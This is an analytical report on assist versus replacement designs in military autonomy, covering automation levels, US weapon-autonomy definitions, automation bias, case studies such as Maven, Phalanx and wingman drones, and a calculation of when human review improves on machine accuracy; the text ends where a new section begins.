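# Assisting or replacing the operator in military autonomy, and testing interfaces for automation bias

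## Autonomy, decision support and automation bias defined

Autonomy in military systems means that weapons, sensors or command software carry out parts of a task that service members used to do. In an assist design, the machine provides information or advice, and nothing happens until a person acts. In a replacement design, the machine carries out the function itself, whether or not anyone supervises it. In both designs, a person is usually still responsible for noticing when the machine is wrong, and people are not always good at this. The best-known failure is automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant.

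An operator at an air-defence console might see an aircraft that the radar has just picked up. The software has opened a track, which is the running record of one object's position, height and speed. It has labelled the aircraft "hostile" and recommends firing. Nobody on board answers the radio. The aircraft is twelve kilometres away and closing at 250 metres a second, so the operator has 48 seconds to decide whether it is an attacker or an airliner off its route. In a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank, John Hawley pointed out that near-autonomous air and missile defences had been around for quite some time, and that experience with existing automated systems "has not all been positive".

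### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task like this one into four stages: acquiring information (radar returns, radio calls, identification codes from an aircraft's transponder), analysing it (what the object is and where it is going), choosing an action (fire, warn, wait) and carrying it out. A machine can take over any of these stages, wholly or partly, without taking over the others. On the console above, the radar and its software do nearly all of the acquiring and most of the analysing. They also propose an action, but they launch nothing until the operator presses a key.

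Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted the model to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. An operator who no longer plots tracks by hand has to judge whether the software has plotted them properly, which is not obviously easier.

The usual yardstick for how far a system is automated comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which set out ten levels at which a person and a computer could share control of underwater vehicles and manipulator arms steered from a distance. The table below paraphrases the version in the 2000 paper and applies it to the console.

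| Level | What the machine does | At the air-defence console |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator reads the raw radar picture, decides and fires or holds |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | The screen lists every available response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best two or three |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The screen shows "engage" |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The system fires after a keypress |
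| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The system counts down and fires unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The system fires and reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The system fires, and the operator can look up what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The system fires, and a message appears if the software rates the event as important enough |
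| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The system fires, and the operator has no part in it |

The most important step for this report is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it in time. The operator may only have to press a single key in either case, but the effect of doing nothing reverses. If the operator freezes for 48 seconds, the missile is held at level 5 but launched at level 6. Level 5 is therefore still an assist design as far as the choice of action is concerned, while level 6 and above are replacement designs.

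A single scale can't describe a whole system, because a machine can be highly automated in analysis but only at level 4 in choosing an action. The ten levels best fit choosing and carrying out actions. The term "degree of automation" covers both how many stages the machine automates and how fully it automates each one.

FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. By that definition, software that classifies tracks but never fires a weapon has still replaced the person who used to classify them. The console replaces the operator at the analysis stage and assists the operator at the choice stage. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a human is "in the loop" because they are talking about different stages.

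### The three weapon categories in US policy

American policy does not use the ten levels. It sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is Directive 3000.09, contains these definitions:

- An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, after someone has switched it on, can pick its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator.
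- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is a kind of autonomous weapon. It also selects and engages by itself, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one whose makers intend it to engage only those individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself in the final approach to the target, provided that the operator still decides what to engage. Writers outside government often use human "in the loop" for roughly this category and human "on the loop" for roughly the operator-supervised one.

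Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, applies the categories to real weapons. The Russian V2U, a drone that can loiter and then dive on a target, can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, which would make it autonomous. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal and detonate by themselves, which fits the semi-autonomous definition.

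Anduril's Altius drones are harder to classify. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator must still make the final decision to engage. The hardware could operate as an autonomous weapon, but the system design and operating procedure make it semi-autonomous. The category depends at least as much on how a force intends to use a weapon as on what the weapon can do, and a change of procedure could change the same drone's category.

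The phrase "specific target group" is also open to dispute. The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and excludes a general class, such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against one such formation, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether each tank is still part of the group the commander selected, or whether the drones, by hunting for tanks one at a time, are now selecting the targets.

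### Why decision-support systems fall outside

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets, classifications or courses of action that a person may accept or reject. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, list several already in military use, including Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other machine learning to help identify targets. They report that a cell of twenty people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

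None of the three definitions covers such software when it stands alone. Each describes a weapon system that engages targets, while this software only produces a targeting list. The directive's scope clause also expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Whether the directive applies therefore depends more on whether the software is part of a weapon system than on what it does. The directive applies to software inside a missile battery that points out potential targets to the crew, because that software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It arguably does not apply to similar software that runs on a headquarters server and sends its suggestions to the same crew.

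Suppose the headquarters software nominates a building, an officer approves it after two seconds, and a guided weapon flies there. Under this definition the weapon is still semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the target, however little thought went into the selection. The amount of thought is left to a separate requirement, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Just Security notes, nobody has given that phrase a formal or agreed definition.

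*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still picture drones or munitions when they read the directive, although the software that directs those munitions increasingly decides what to strike. It proposes counting as an autonomous weapon any agent, embodied or purely software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would cover command software that fires on its own but not clearly a decision-support system that waits for an operator's approval, even though the paper also argues that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. On June 5, 2026, a White House memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The definitions above are from the January 2023 version.

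### Errors of reliance

Suppose the console's "hostile" label is wrong and the aircraft is an airliner. Its transponder is sending a civilian code and it is climbing, which an attacker would have little reason to do at that range. An operator who has this information on the screen but still accepts the label is showing automation bias. If the operator then fires, that is a commission error, which means acting on wrong machine advice.

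An omission error occurs when an operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a small drone flies in low and slow, and the software classifies it as a bird and sounds no alarm. The operator could see the drone's radar returns, but has come to treat silence as an all-clear and does not check them, so the drone gets through.

Neither kind of error proves bias. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 tracks the software labels hostile are hostile, and that nothing else on the screen contradicts the label. An operator who fires and hits the one exception has made a commission error, but has weighed the available evidence about as well as anyone could. Because bias depends on how much weight a person gives the machine rather than on how the decision turns out, a count of accidents alone can't show how biased a crew is.

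That operator may still have been complacent. Complacency means monitoring a machine less than its error rate and the consequences of a mistake warrant. Suppose a crew on a long, quiet deployment has stopped comparing the software's labels with the schedule of civilian flights, although the battery sits under an air route and the software has confused airliners with bombers before. The crew is complacent even if it goes months without an error. Kahn and colleagues include reduced monitoring in automation bias, but the two are worth separating because an observer has to look for complacency in what people check and for bias in what they decide.

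Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: people reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own wrong judgement instead. They suggest that aversion gets less attention than bias partly because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. The Vincennes fits that explanation badly, because the crew's distrust of the machine led to a missile launch.

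According to Kahn and colleagues, strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but a person who is free of bias need not be averse, so the two are not simply opposite ends of one scale. That seems right for one person using one machine at one moment. Over time, though, the same operator could approve routine tracks for weeks without checking them and then, after one embarrassing false alarm, stop trusting the software altogether.

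The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. At the console, an operator would accept the label "hostile" for a fast, steeply falling track that behaves like a ballistic missile, and reject it for the climbing aircraft with the civilian code. A single score can hide a failure at one of these two tasks. If the software labels 95 of 100 tracks correctly, an operator who always agrees with it is also right 95 times, but only because the software was, and catches none of its five mistakes.

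### Bias and obedience

Operators may also agree with the machine because of their orders rather than their psychology. A commander expecting a mass missile attack might order crews to engage every track inside a certain zone that the software labels hostile with at least 90 per cent confidence. If an operator fires on such a track and the aircraft turns out to be friendly, the operator acted on wrong advice, but the organisation chose to accept that risk. That choice may have been sensible if hesitation would have led to more deaths than the occasional misidentification.

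Kahn and colleagues treat over-reliance as human error unless standing procedures instruct operators to implement recommendations without critical thinking. Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations, may fall under this exception, although they do not present it that way. Early reports described operators with only seconds to decide on each strike. In a footnote on a separate point, Kahn and colleagues draw on later reporting from 2024 to judge that this was probably incorrect, and that the military's use of the system reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If they are right, retraining the operators would have changed little, because commanders had set the threshold.

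In practice the two causes can be hard to tell apart. A headquarters that gives each operator twenty seconds per target and a long queue leaves little time to do anything but trust the machine, even if its orders never say to. One way to separate the causes is to relax the order or the time limit and see whether the operators start checking. If they do, the rule was the cause, but if they still approve everything, at least some of the problem lies with them. A commander may also have chosen the 90 per cent threshold because of an inflated view of the software, in which case the commander is showing automation bias.

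## How assist and replacement designs divide the work

A threshold such as 90 per cent confidence governs only one step of an engagement, the decision to fire. Before that, a person or machine has to detect, track and identify the aircraft, and afterwards someone has to find out whether the shot worked. A quick test of whether a machine assists or replaces its operator at a given step is what happens if the operator does nothing.

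### One engagement, step by step

The table below follows the approaching aircraft through a battery that fires only with approval, which is management by consent.

| Step | What the machine does | What the operator sees | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Separates a radar echo from birds, rain and ground clutter | A new symbol | The symbol stays, and any echo the software discarded stays hidden |
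| Track | Joins successive echoes into one path and computes height, speed and heading | The symbol moving, with figures beside it | The track continues, along with any mistake in it, such as two aircraft merged into one |
| Identify | Compares the track with transponder replies, air routes and threat profiles | The label "hostile" | The label stands and feeds the next step |
| Decide | Ranks the threats and recommends a shot | A prompt to approve | Nothing launches, and the aircraft keeps coming |
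| Fire | After the keypress, chooses a launcher, launches and guides the missile | The missile's path | The missile flies on unless someone aborts it |
| Assess | Checks whether the target's track breaks up or continues | "Destroyed" or "missed" | The software's verdict stands |

The machine's detections, tracks and identifications stand unless the operator changes them, but its recommendation to fire takes effect only if the operator approves it. An operator who doubts the recommendation can therefore just wait, while one who doubts the label "hostile" has to open the track's details, find a reason and change the label by hand.

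The steps also share a limited amount of time. The aircraft will be overhead in 48 seconds, but the operator has less time than that to decide. Suppose the battery has to destroy it at least three kilometres out, and its missiles average 800 metres a second. The crew then has to fire within about 32 seconds of detection. If it wants to keep a second shot in reserve, and needs five seconds to see whether the first one hit, it has to fire the first within about 21 seconds. Software that assessed the first shot instantly would give the operator six or seven more seconds to decide. Replacing people at one step can therefore leave more time for human judgement at another, which is easy to miss if one thinks of the two designs as alternatives for the whole system.

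### Four designs, ordered by what inaction does

In an advice-only design, the screen shows a label and perhaps a recommendation, and the operator has to set up the shot, so even agreeing with the machine takes some work. Under management by consent, the machine prepares the shot and the operator approves it with one keypress, which makes agreeing easier than checking. In both designs, nothing is fired if the operator does nothing. Under management by exception, the missile launches unless the operator presses a key in time to stop it. Under full delegation, nobody can object once the machine is running.

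People still make decisions under full delegation, but earlier. An undated opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post lists what the commander sets beforehand, which includes the mission, its boundaries, the rules of engagement, the conditions for aborting and the confidence level the machine must reach before it acts. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a future air-to air missile that a pilot launches after a commander authorises force. The missile's seeker then searches for a target using computer vision, and no one can overrule it. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, counts both the authorisation and the launch as human judgement.

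The borders between these designs depend on circumstances as well as software. A system that gives the operator two seconds to veto is nominally management by exception, but in practice it is close to full delegation. The default also determines what happens if the radio link to the operator fails. A weapon that needs consent cannot fire, while one that fires unless vetoed will fire every time.

Suppose an attacker that gets through would kill 30 people at the base, and an airliner shot down by mistake would be carrying 150. If *p* is the probability that the aircraft is an attacker, holding fire would lead to 30*p* deaths on average, and firing to 150(1 − *p*), assuming the shot hits. Firing is the less deadly default only if 30*p* is greater than 150(1 − *p*), which means *p* must exceed five-sixths. On a warship with 300 people at risk, the threshold falls to one-third. The calculation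 leaves out a great deal, including escalation and the chance of a second shot, but it shows how a navy could sensibly require consent in a busy strait in peacetime and accept management by exception under attack. Even if the sensors are no better in wartime, *p* is higher because far more of the fast objects heading for the ship are missiles.

Adaptive schemes build that change into the system, moving work to the machine when the load rises and back to the person when it falls. A 1992 report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, considered several triggers for the switch: an event such as a new threat, a drop in the operator's performance, a bodily sign of strain such as a change in heart rate, or a model that predicts overload. Automatic switching saves a busy operator effort but makes the system harder to predict.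 The operator can instead control the switching. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), compared this to using a sports team's playbook, where the operator calls a play and the machine works out the moves.

The unpredictability matters more for weapons than for a cockpit display. Suppose a battery switches from management by consent to management by exception when more than five tracks are inbound. The switch comes when the operator is most likely to miss a message, and an operator who misses this one will still think that doing nothing holds fire, when the battery will now fire unless the operator stops it.

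### Maven: assistance in targeting

The Maven Smart System is an assist design at the decision stage because it does not strike a suggested target if nobody at headquarters acts on the suggestion. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

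In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The decision also made Maven, in effect, the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect its services' networks. According to CSIS, Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and does not plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones.

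Inaction has a different effect earlier in the process. When computer vision searches the images and staff look only at what it has marked, they can reject its suggestions but won't see any vehicles it missed. Unless someone also searches a sample of the images by hand, the software has replaced the people who used to search them.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance: one function replaced

The pilot aboard an F-16 fighter does nearly all of a fighter pilot's usual work. In 2014, the US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 to take over one function, avoiding the ground when the pilot fails to. The software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights. If it calculates that a crash is about to become unavoidable, it takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times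 the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override the system.

Older systems assisted the pilot in the same danger with a voice warning to pull up, which doesn't help a pilot who is unconscious. On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn, and the F-16 dived towards the ground while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The automatic system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

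The collision-avoidance software works as a replacement partly because its function is narrow. The terrain is fixed and involves no deception, physics determines the flight path over the next few seconds, and almost no pilot intends to hit the ground. The developers also ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. The software therefore acts only after a competent pilot would have done so, and the two seldom compete for the controls. Very little of this applies to deciding whether an aircraft is hostile.

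### Phalanx: a gun with a switch

The Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that US warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. According to the US Navy, the gun can by itself search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and assess whether it has destroyed them. Horowitz writes that a human normally controls it directly, but the operator can activate an automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage. In that mode, the gun fires if the operator does nothing.

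In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx in the Red Sea against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. At 300 metres a second, a plausible speed for such a missile, it would have hit the ship in a little over five seconds. A person could perhaps have pressed a key in that time but could hardly have weighed any evidence. The useful human decision was whether to turn on the automatic mode, which depends on things an officer can know minutes or hours ahead, such as whether anyone has been firing missiles and whether friendly aircraft are nearby.

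Horowitz describes the gun as an autonomous weapon that still involves human judgement, from the commander who authorises its use and the operator who turns the switch. The Pentagon's directive exempts it from the extra review by senior officials that some other autonomous weapons need, because it is purely defensive. It is also the simpler kind of adaptive scheme, since a person does the switching.

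### Wingman drones in late 2026

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and carry extra missiles for them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reported that the service chose two designs for production in June 2026, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, with at least 150 aircraft due by the end of the decade. The target has since grown to at least 500 by 2032, according to Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. The YFQ-44A fired its first air-to-air missile in July, and the YFQ-42A had done so by the end of November. Both fired at digital targets, so neither test involved an aircraft that the software might have misidentified.

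The division of work differs sharply between flying and shooting. In early October, an F-22 pilot controlled one of the drones, a YFQ-44A, from the cockpit for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the pilot issuing high-level tactical directives, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. For flying, this is therefore a replacement design. The Air Force called the pilot an airborne "quarterback", which is close to the language of Miller and Parasuraman's playbook.

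Weapon release uses management by consent. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* reports that the aircraft carried out the complete firing sequence itself once an operator had authorised the shot. If the pilot does nothing, the drone therefore keeps flying but does not fire.

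That rule is a policy about the current aircraft, and software could change it. Horowitz imagines a second generation that, once a commander authorises it to attack enemy bombers, launches missiles at any bomber it identifies. In the terms used for the Phalanx, the keypress would authorise the mission rather than each shot.

### Fitts's list and the substitution myth

An older way to divide the work starts with what each party is good at. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which compared people with the machines of the day. Its list, slightly shortened, ran as follows:

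| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Computing and deductive reasoning |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
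| Judgement | |

Engineers still use versions of the 1951 list, and some of it still holds. The Phalanx, for example, does the quick, forceful, repetitive work that the list assigned to machines. But the list compared people with the machines of 1951, and machines now do some of what it assigned to people. Maven finds patterns in images, and no officer can match a database for recall. If engineers give each task to whichever party does it better, machines take over more tasks as they improve, and people are left with whatever nobody has managed to automate, plus the job of monitoring the machines. The 1951 report warned against assuming that people could successfully monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down.

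A deeper objection is that tasks change when a machine takes them over. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and Woods attacked what they and others call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take a person's place in a system without changing anything else. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that giving a function to a machine creates new work for people, such as setting the machine up, monitoring it and stepping in when it goes wrong, and that this work brings new ways to fail rather than simply removing a human weakness.

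The wingman drones take flying and much of the risk away from one human pilot, but give the pilot in the other cockpit a second aircraft to manage. In earlier trials the pilot did this on a tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice-president admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard. A test in February 2026 replaced that setup with autonomy software running on the F-22 itself and a new pilot interface. Rogoway still lists how pilots will control the drones among the problems the Air Force is working on.

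Maven also changed its users' work. If twenty people now match the output of a cell of two thousand, each is responsible for about a hundred times as many targets as before. They can't be doing the old job that much faster, so most of their work must now be reviewing the software's output and deciding whether to believe it.

The strength of the objection depends on who remains responsible for the function. F-16 pilots do not have to supervise the collision-avoidance software or approve its output, and it rarely interferes with their flying, so replacement there comes fairly close to simple substitution. Maven's staff, however, are still responsible for its output. The myth does the most damage when a planner counts the labour saved but not the work of checking the output.

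### The case for replacement

Speed is the easiest argument to make for replacing the operator. Suppose six missiles arrive within 30 seconds and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each one. Three go unjudged, and under management by consent those three get through. Training might cut the ten seconds to seven, but not to two. This argument applies only to steps that are too fast for people, and only while they are too fast, so it supports giving the Phalanx an automatic mode more strongly than it supports leaving that mode on.

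Lost links are a broader reason for autonomy. According to CSIS, most drones today depend on a "tether", a continuous link to an operator who flies them, identifies targets and fires. Electronic warfare, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link, and most of the drones are useless without it. Horowitz expects the same problem on a larger scale in the Indo-Pacific, where American forces are preparing to fight without reliable communications.

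A person can often still choose the target even if the drone later loses its link. If an operator has already picked the target, the drone only needs to navigate and steer itself there after the link fails, as the drones in Operation Spiderweb could. A lost link forces the drone to choose a target only when nobody can know the target before launch. That may be common with mobile launchers or aircraft, but it is rare with bridges and parked bombers.

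There are also too few operators. CSIS counts three to six people behind each small-drone strike in Ukraine: a pilot for each drone in the package, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander making the decision. A thousand such missions at once would take three to six thousand people. Automating the flying removes the need for most of them, but if a person must still approve each attack, approval limits how many attacks can go ahead. Suppose each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes and a careful decision takes 30 seconds. Twenty drones would then take up all of one operator's time, and because targets appear at uneven intervals, a queue would build up with well under twenty drones. The force can hire more operators, accept the delay, or let the decisions get less careful. Decisions can get less careful without anyone choosing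 that, which is a fair argument for openly delegating them instead.

The Jerusalem Post piece combines these arguments by dividing the work by place. In headquarters, where the problem is too much information, the machine should filter and propose while the commander decides. At the front, where decisions take seconds and links fail, the machine should act within limits the commander has set. The piece says this "does not mean replacing humans", but it also says that machines at the front are already making tactical decisions, which is replacement even if a person set the limits. Still, the division seems sensible, provided that the commander can foresee what the machine will meet inside those limits.

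### The case for assistance

The situations an autonomous weapon will face are hardest to foresee on the ground. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that such weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. But on a city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging out laundry. Soldiers infer intent from context and behaviour, while software, on Ramos's account, compares pixels with learned patterns and returns a probability. Horowitz offers a similar rule of thumb, that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see how autonomy could work, and he places a tank that fights by itself among the hardest things to build and test. Horowitz ties the limit to current technology, whereas Ramos thinks that more data and computing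 power will not remove it. Horowitz's position is safer given the pace of AI, although an enemy who deliberately imitates civilians will be hard for any observer to read.

Ramos draws on his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team were consistent, so he authorised his men to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The episode supports assistance better than it supports human judgement, which failed, but only if the software had an independent source of information. Software given the same intercepts and sniper reports would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion.

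The legal argument also depends on context. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The first duty is partly recognition, which machines may come to do well. The second requires someone to judge an objective's military value, which changes over the campaign. A commander can make that judgment in advance for enemy bombers over the ocean, but could hardly do so for every house in a town.

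Ramos's story best illustrates accountability, because he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly say this about a sufficiently autonomous weapon, because the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Horowitz answers that the commander who authorised the mission remains accountable, as with any other weapon. That works if the commander could reasonably foresee what the weapon would attack. Otherwise, the commander takes the blame for a mistake they had little chance to prevent.

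Assistance does not guarantee accountability. An officer who approves a target every few seconds may be signing off on them without judging any. Measurement is needed to determine whether this kind of human check improves on the machine alone.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original 2012 directive, rejected the choice between people and machines. His *Centaur Warfighting* (2016) takes its name from "centaur" chess teams, which paired a human with a computer. He separated three jobs that people do in an engagement: operating the weapon, judging as moral agents whether the attack is right, and serving as a fail-safe when something goes wrong. Machines can take over much of the operating while people keep the other two jobs. This division improves on Fitts's list because it gives a reason to keep a person in the system even after the machine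 can shoot better. Scharre acknowledged that it requires a working link and enough time for the person to take part, so it does not answer the arguments based on speed and jamming.

In their reply, *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), Sparrow and Henschke expect machines to direct people in many future teams. They compare these teams to a minotaur, which has an animal's head on a human body, rather than a centaur, which has a human head on an animal's body. Computers have advanced faster at planning and analysis than robots have at climbing stairs, searching rooms and handling unfamiliar objects, so in ground combat it may be easier to replace officers' planning and analysis than soldiers' physical work. They also see moral pressure to let machines direct people, because a commander will find it hard to justify ignoring software's orders if following them gets fewer soldiers killed.

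The prediction fits some kinds of war better than others. In the October air test, a human directed a machine, as Scharre would want. In Ukraine, according to CSIS, drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, so machines are also doing much of the physical work of fighting. Taking and holding ground still needs infantry, and the minotaur seems quite plausible there.

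An assist design could also end up replacing the operator's judgment in practice. Suppose a platoon leader's tablet recommends a route, a time and a building to clear, and the leader is free to refuse. If the leader refuses and two soldiers die, an inquiry will examine why the leader ignored the software, but if they die after the leader follows the advice, the inquiry will probably be about the software. After a few such inquiries, platoon leaders would have good reason to treat the advice as an order, even though the system still waits for their approval.

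## When a human check improves on the machine alone

A human check can improve on a machine's accuracy only by changing some of its outputs, and each change can correct a mistake or introduce one.

### The break-even point

Take a machine that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether a track is hostile, and an operator who can reverse any of them. How accurate they are together depends on three numbers:

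- *a*, the machine's accuracy
- *d*, the share of the machine's errors that the operator corrects
- *f*, the share of the machine's correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides

The pair gets a case right if the machine is right and the operator leaves it alone, or if the machine is wrong and the operator corrects it:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*, meaning the operator corrects more answers than they spoil. The check therefore helps as long as the machine's accuracy is below *d*/(*d* + *f*).

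Suppose an operator catches 40 per cent of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of its correct outputs. If the machine is right 900 times in 1,000, the operator corrects 40 of the 100 errors and overrides 27 correct outputs, a net gain of 13. If the machine is right 980 times, the same operator corrects eight errors and overrides about 29 correct outputs, a net loss of about 21. At these rates, the human check improves on the machine alone only when the machine's accuracy is below about 93 per cent.

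| Machine alone | Machine and operator (*d* = 0.40, *f* = 0.03) | Highest *f* at which the check still helps, if *d* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79.9% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 91.3% | 4.4% |
| 93% | 93.0% | 3.0% |
| 98% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 96.4% | 0.4% |

If a machine is right 98 per cent of the time, an operator improves on it only if they are more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. An operator who wrongly overrides 3 per cent of correct outputs makes the results worse, even if they catch every error.

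An operator can improve on the machine without being more accurate than it, but must be selective about when to step in. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, an operator who ignores it and decides every case afresh with 85 per cent accuracy will reduce overall accuracy to 85 per cent. The same operator might improve on the machine by overriding it only when the evidence against it is plain.

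In practice, *d* and *f* change with the machine. People check a reliable machine less, so an upgrade that raises *a* will probably lower *d*. A force therefore can't assume that a crew whose checks improved on last year's software alone will do the same with this year's.

### When one error is worse than the other

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a wrongful strike and a missed target seldom do the same harm.

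If the 98 per cent machine assesses 1,000 tracks, half of them hostile, it correctly recommends firing on 490 and holding fire on 490. It wrongly recommends firing on ten and holding fire on ten. If the operator reviews only the recommendations to fire, with *d* and *f* as before, the review stops four of the ten wrongful strikes and lets about 15 real targets go. Overall accuracy falls from 98 to about 97 per cent. But if a commander considers a wrongful strike ten times as bad as a missed target, preventing four wrongful strikes avoids as much harm as 40 missed targets would cause, and the review adds only about 15. In general, if *s* is the share of firing recommendations that are right, *W* the harm of a wrongful strike and *M* the harm of a missed target, the review is worthwhile when (1 − *s*)*dW* is greater than *sfM*. In this example, *W* must be more than about 3.7 times *M*.

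The same operator could do a lot of damage if they could also order strikes that the machine had advised against. They would hit four targets that the machine would have missed but cause about 15 wrongful strikes, and the total number of wrongful strikes would roughly double, from ten to 21. Management by consent suits this case well, provided that the operator can easily block a shot but can't easily start one.

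The value of a veto also depends on how common real targets are. In a quiet month, perhaps one track in 1,000 is hostile. Software that classifies both hostile and harmless aircraft correctly 98 per cent of the time would then recommend firing on about 20 harmless aircraft for every attacker. A human reviewing those recommendations would spare eight of the 20, with only a 3 per cent chance of letting the attacker go. The review is clearly worth doing, but the system would still shoot down the other 12, so no navy should field it.

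A force could also reduce wrongful strikes without an operator by raising the confidence threshold at which the software recommends firing. If a stricter threshold prevented four wrongful strikes while letting ten targets go, it would do better than the operator, who lets 15 go. The greater harm of a wrongful strike therefore doesn't justify a human check by itself. The operator also needs to have information that the software lacks, or to interpret the same evidence better.

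### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

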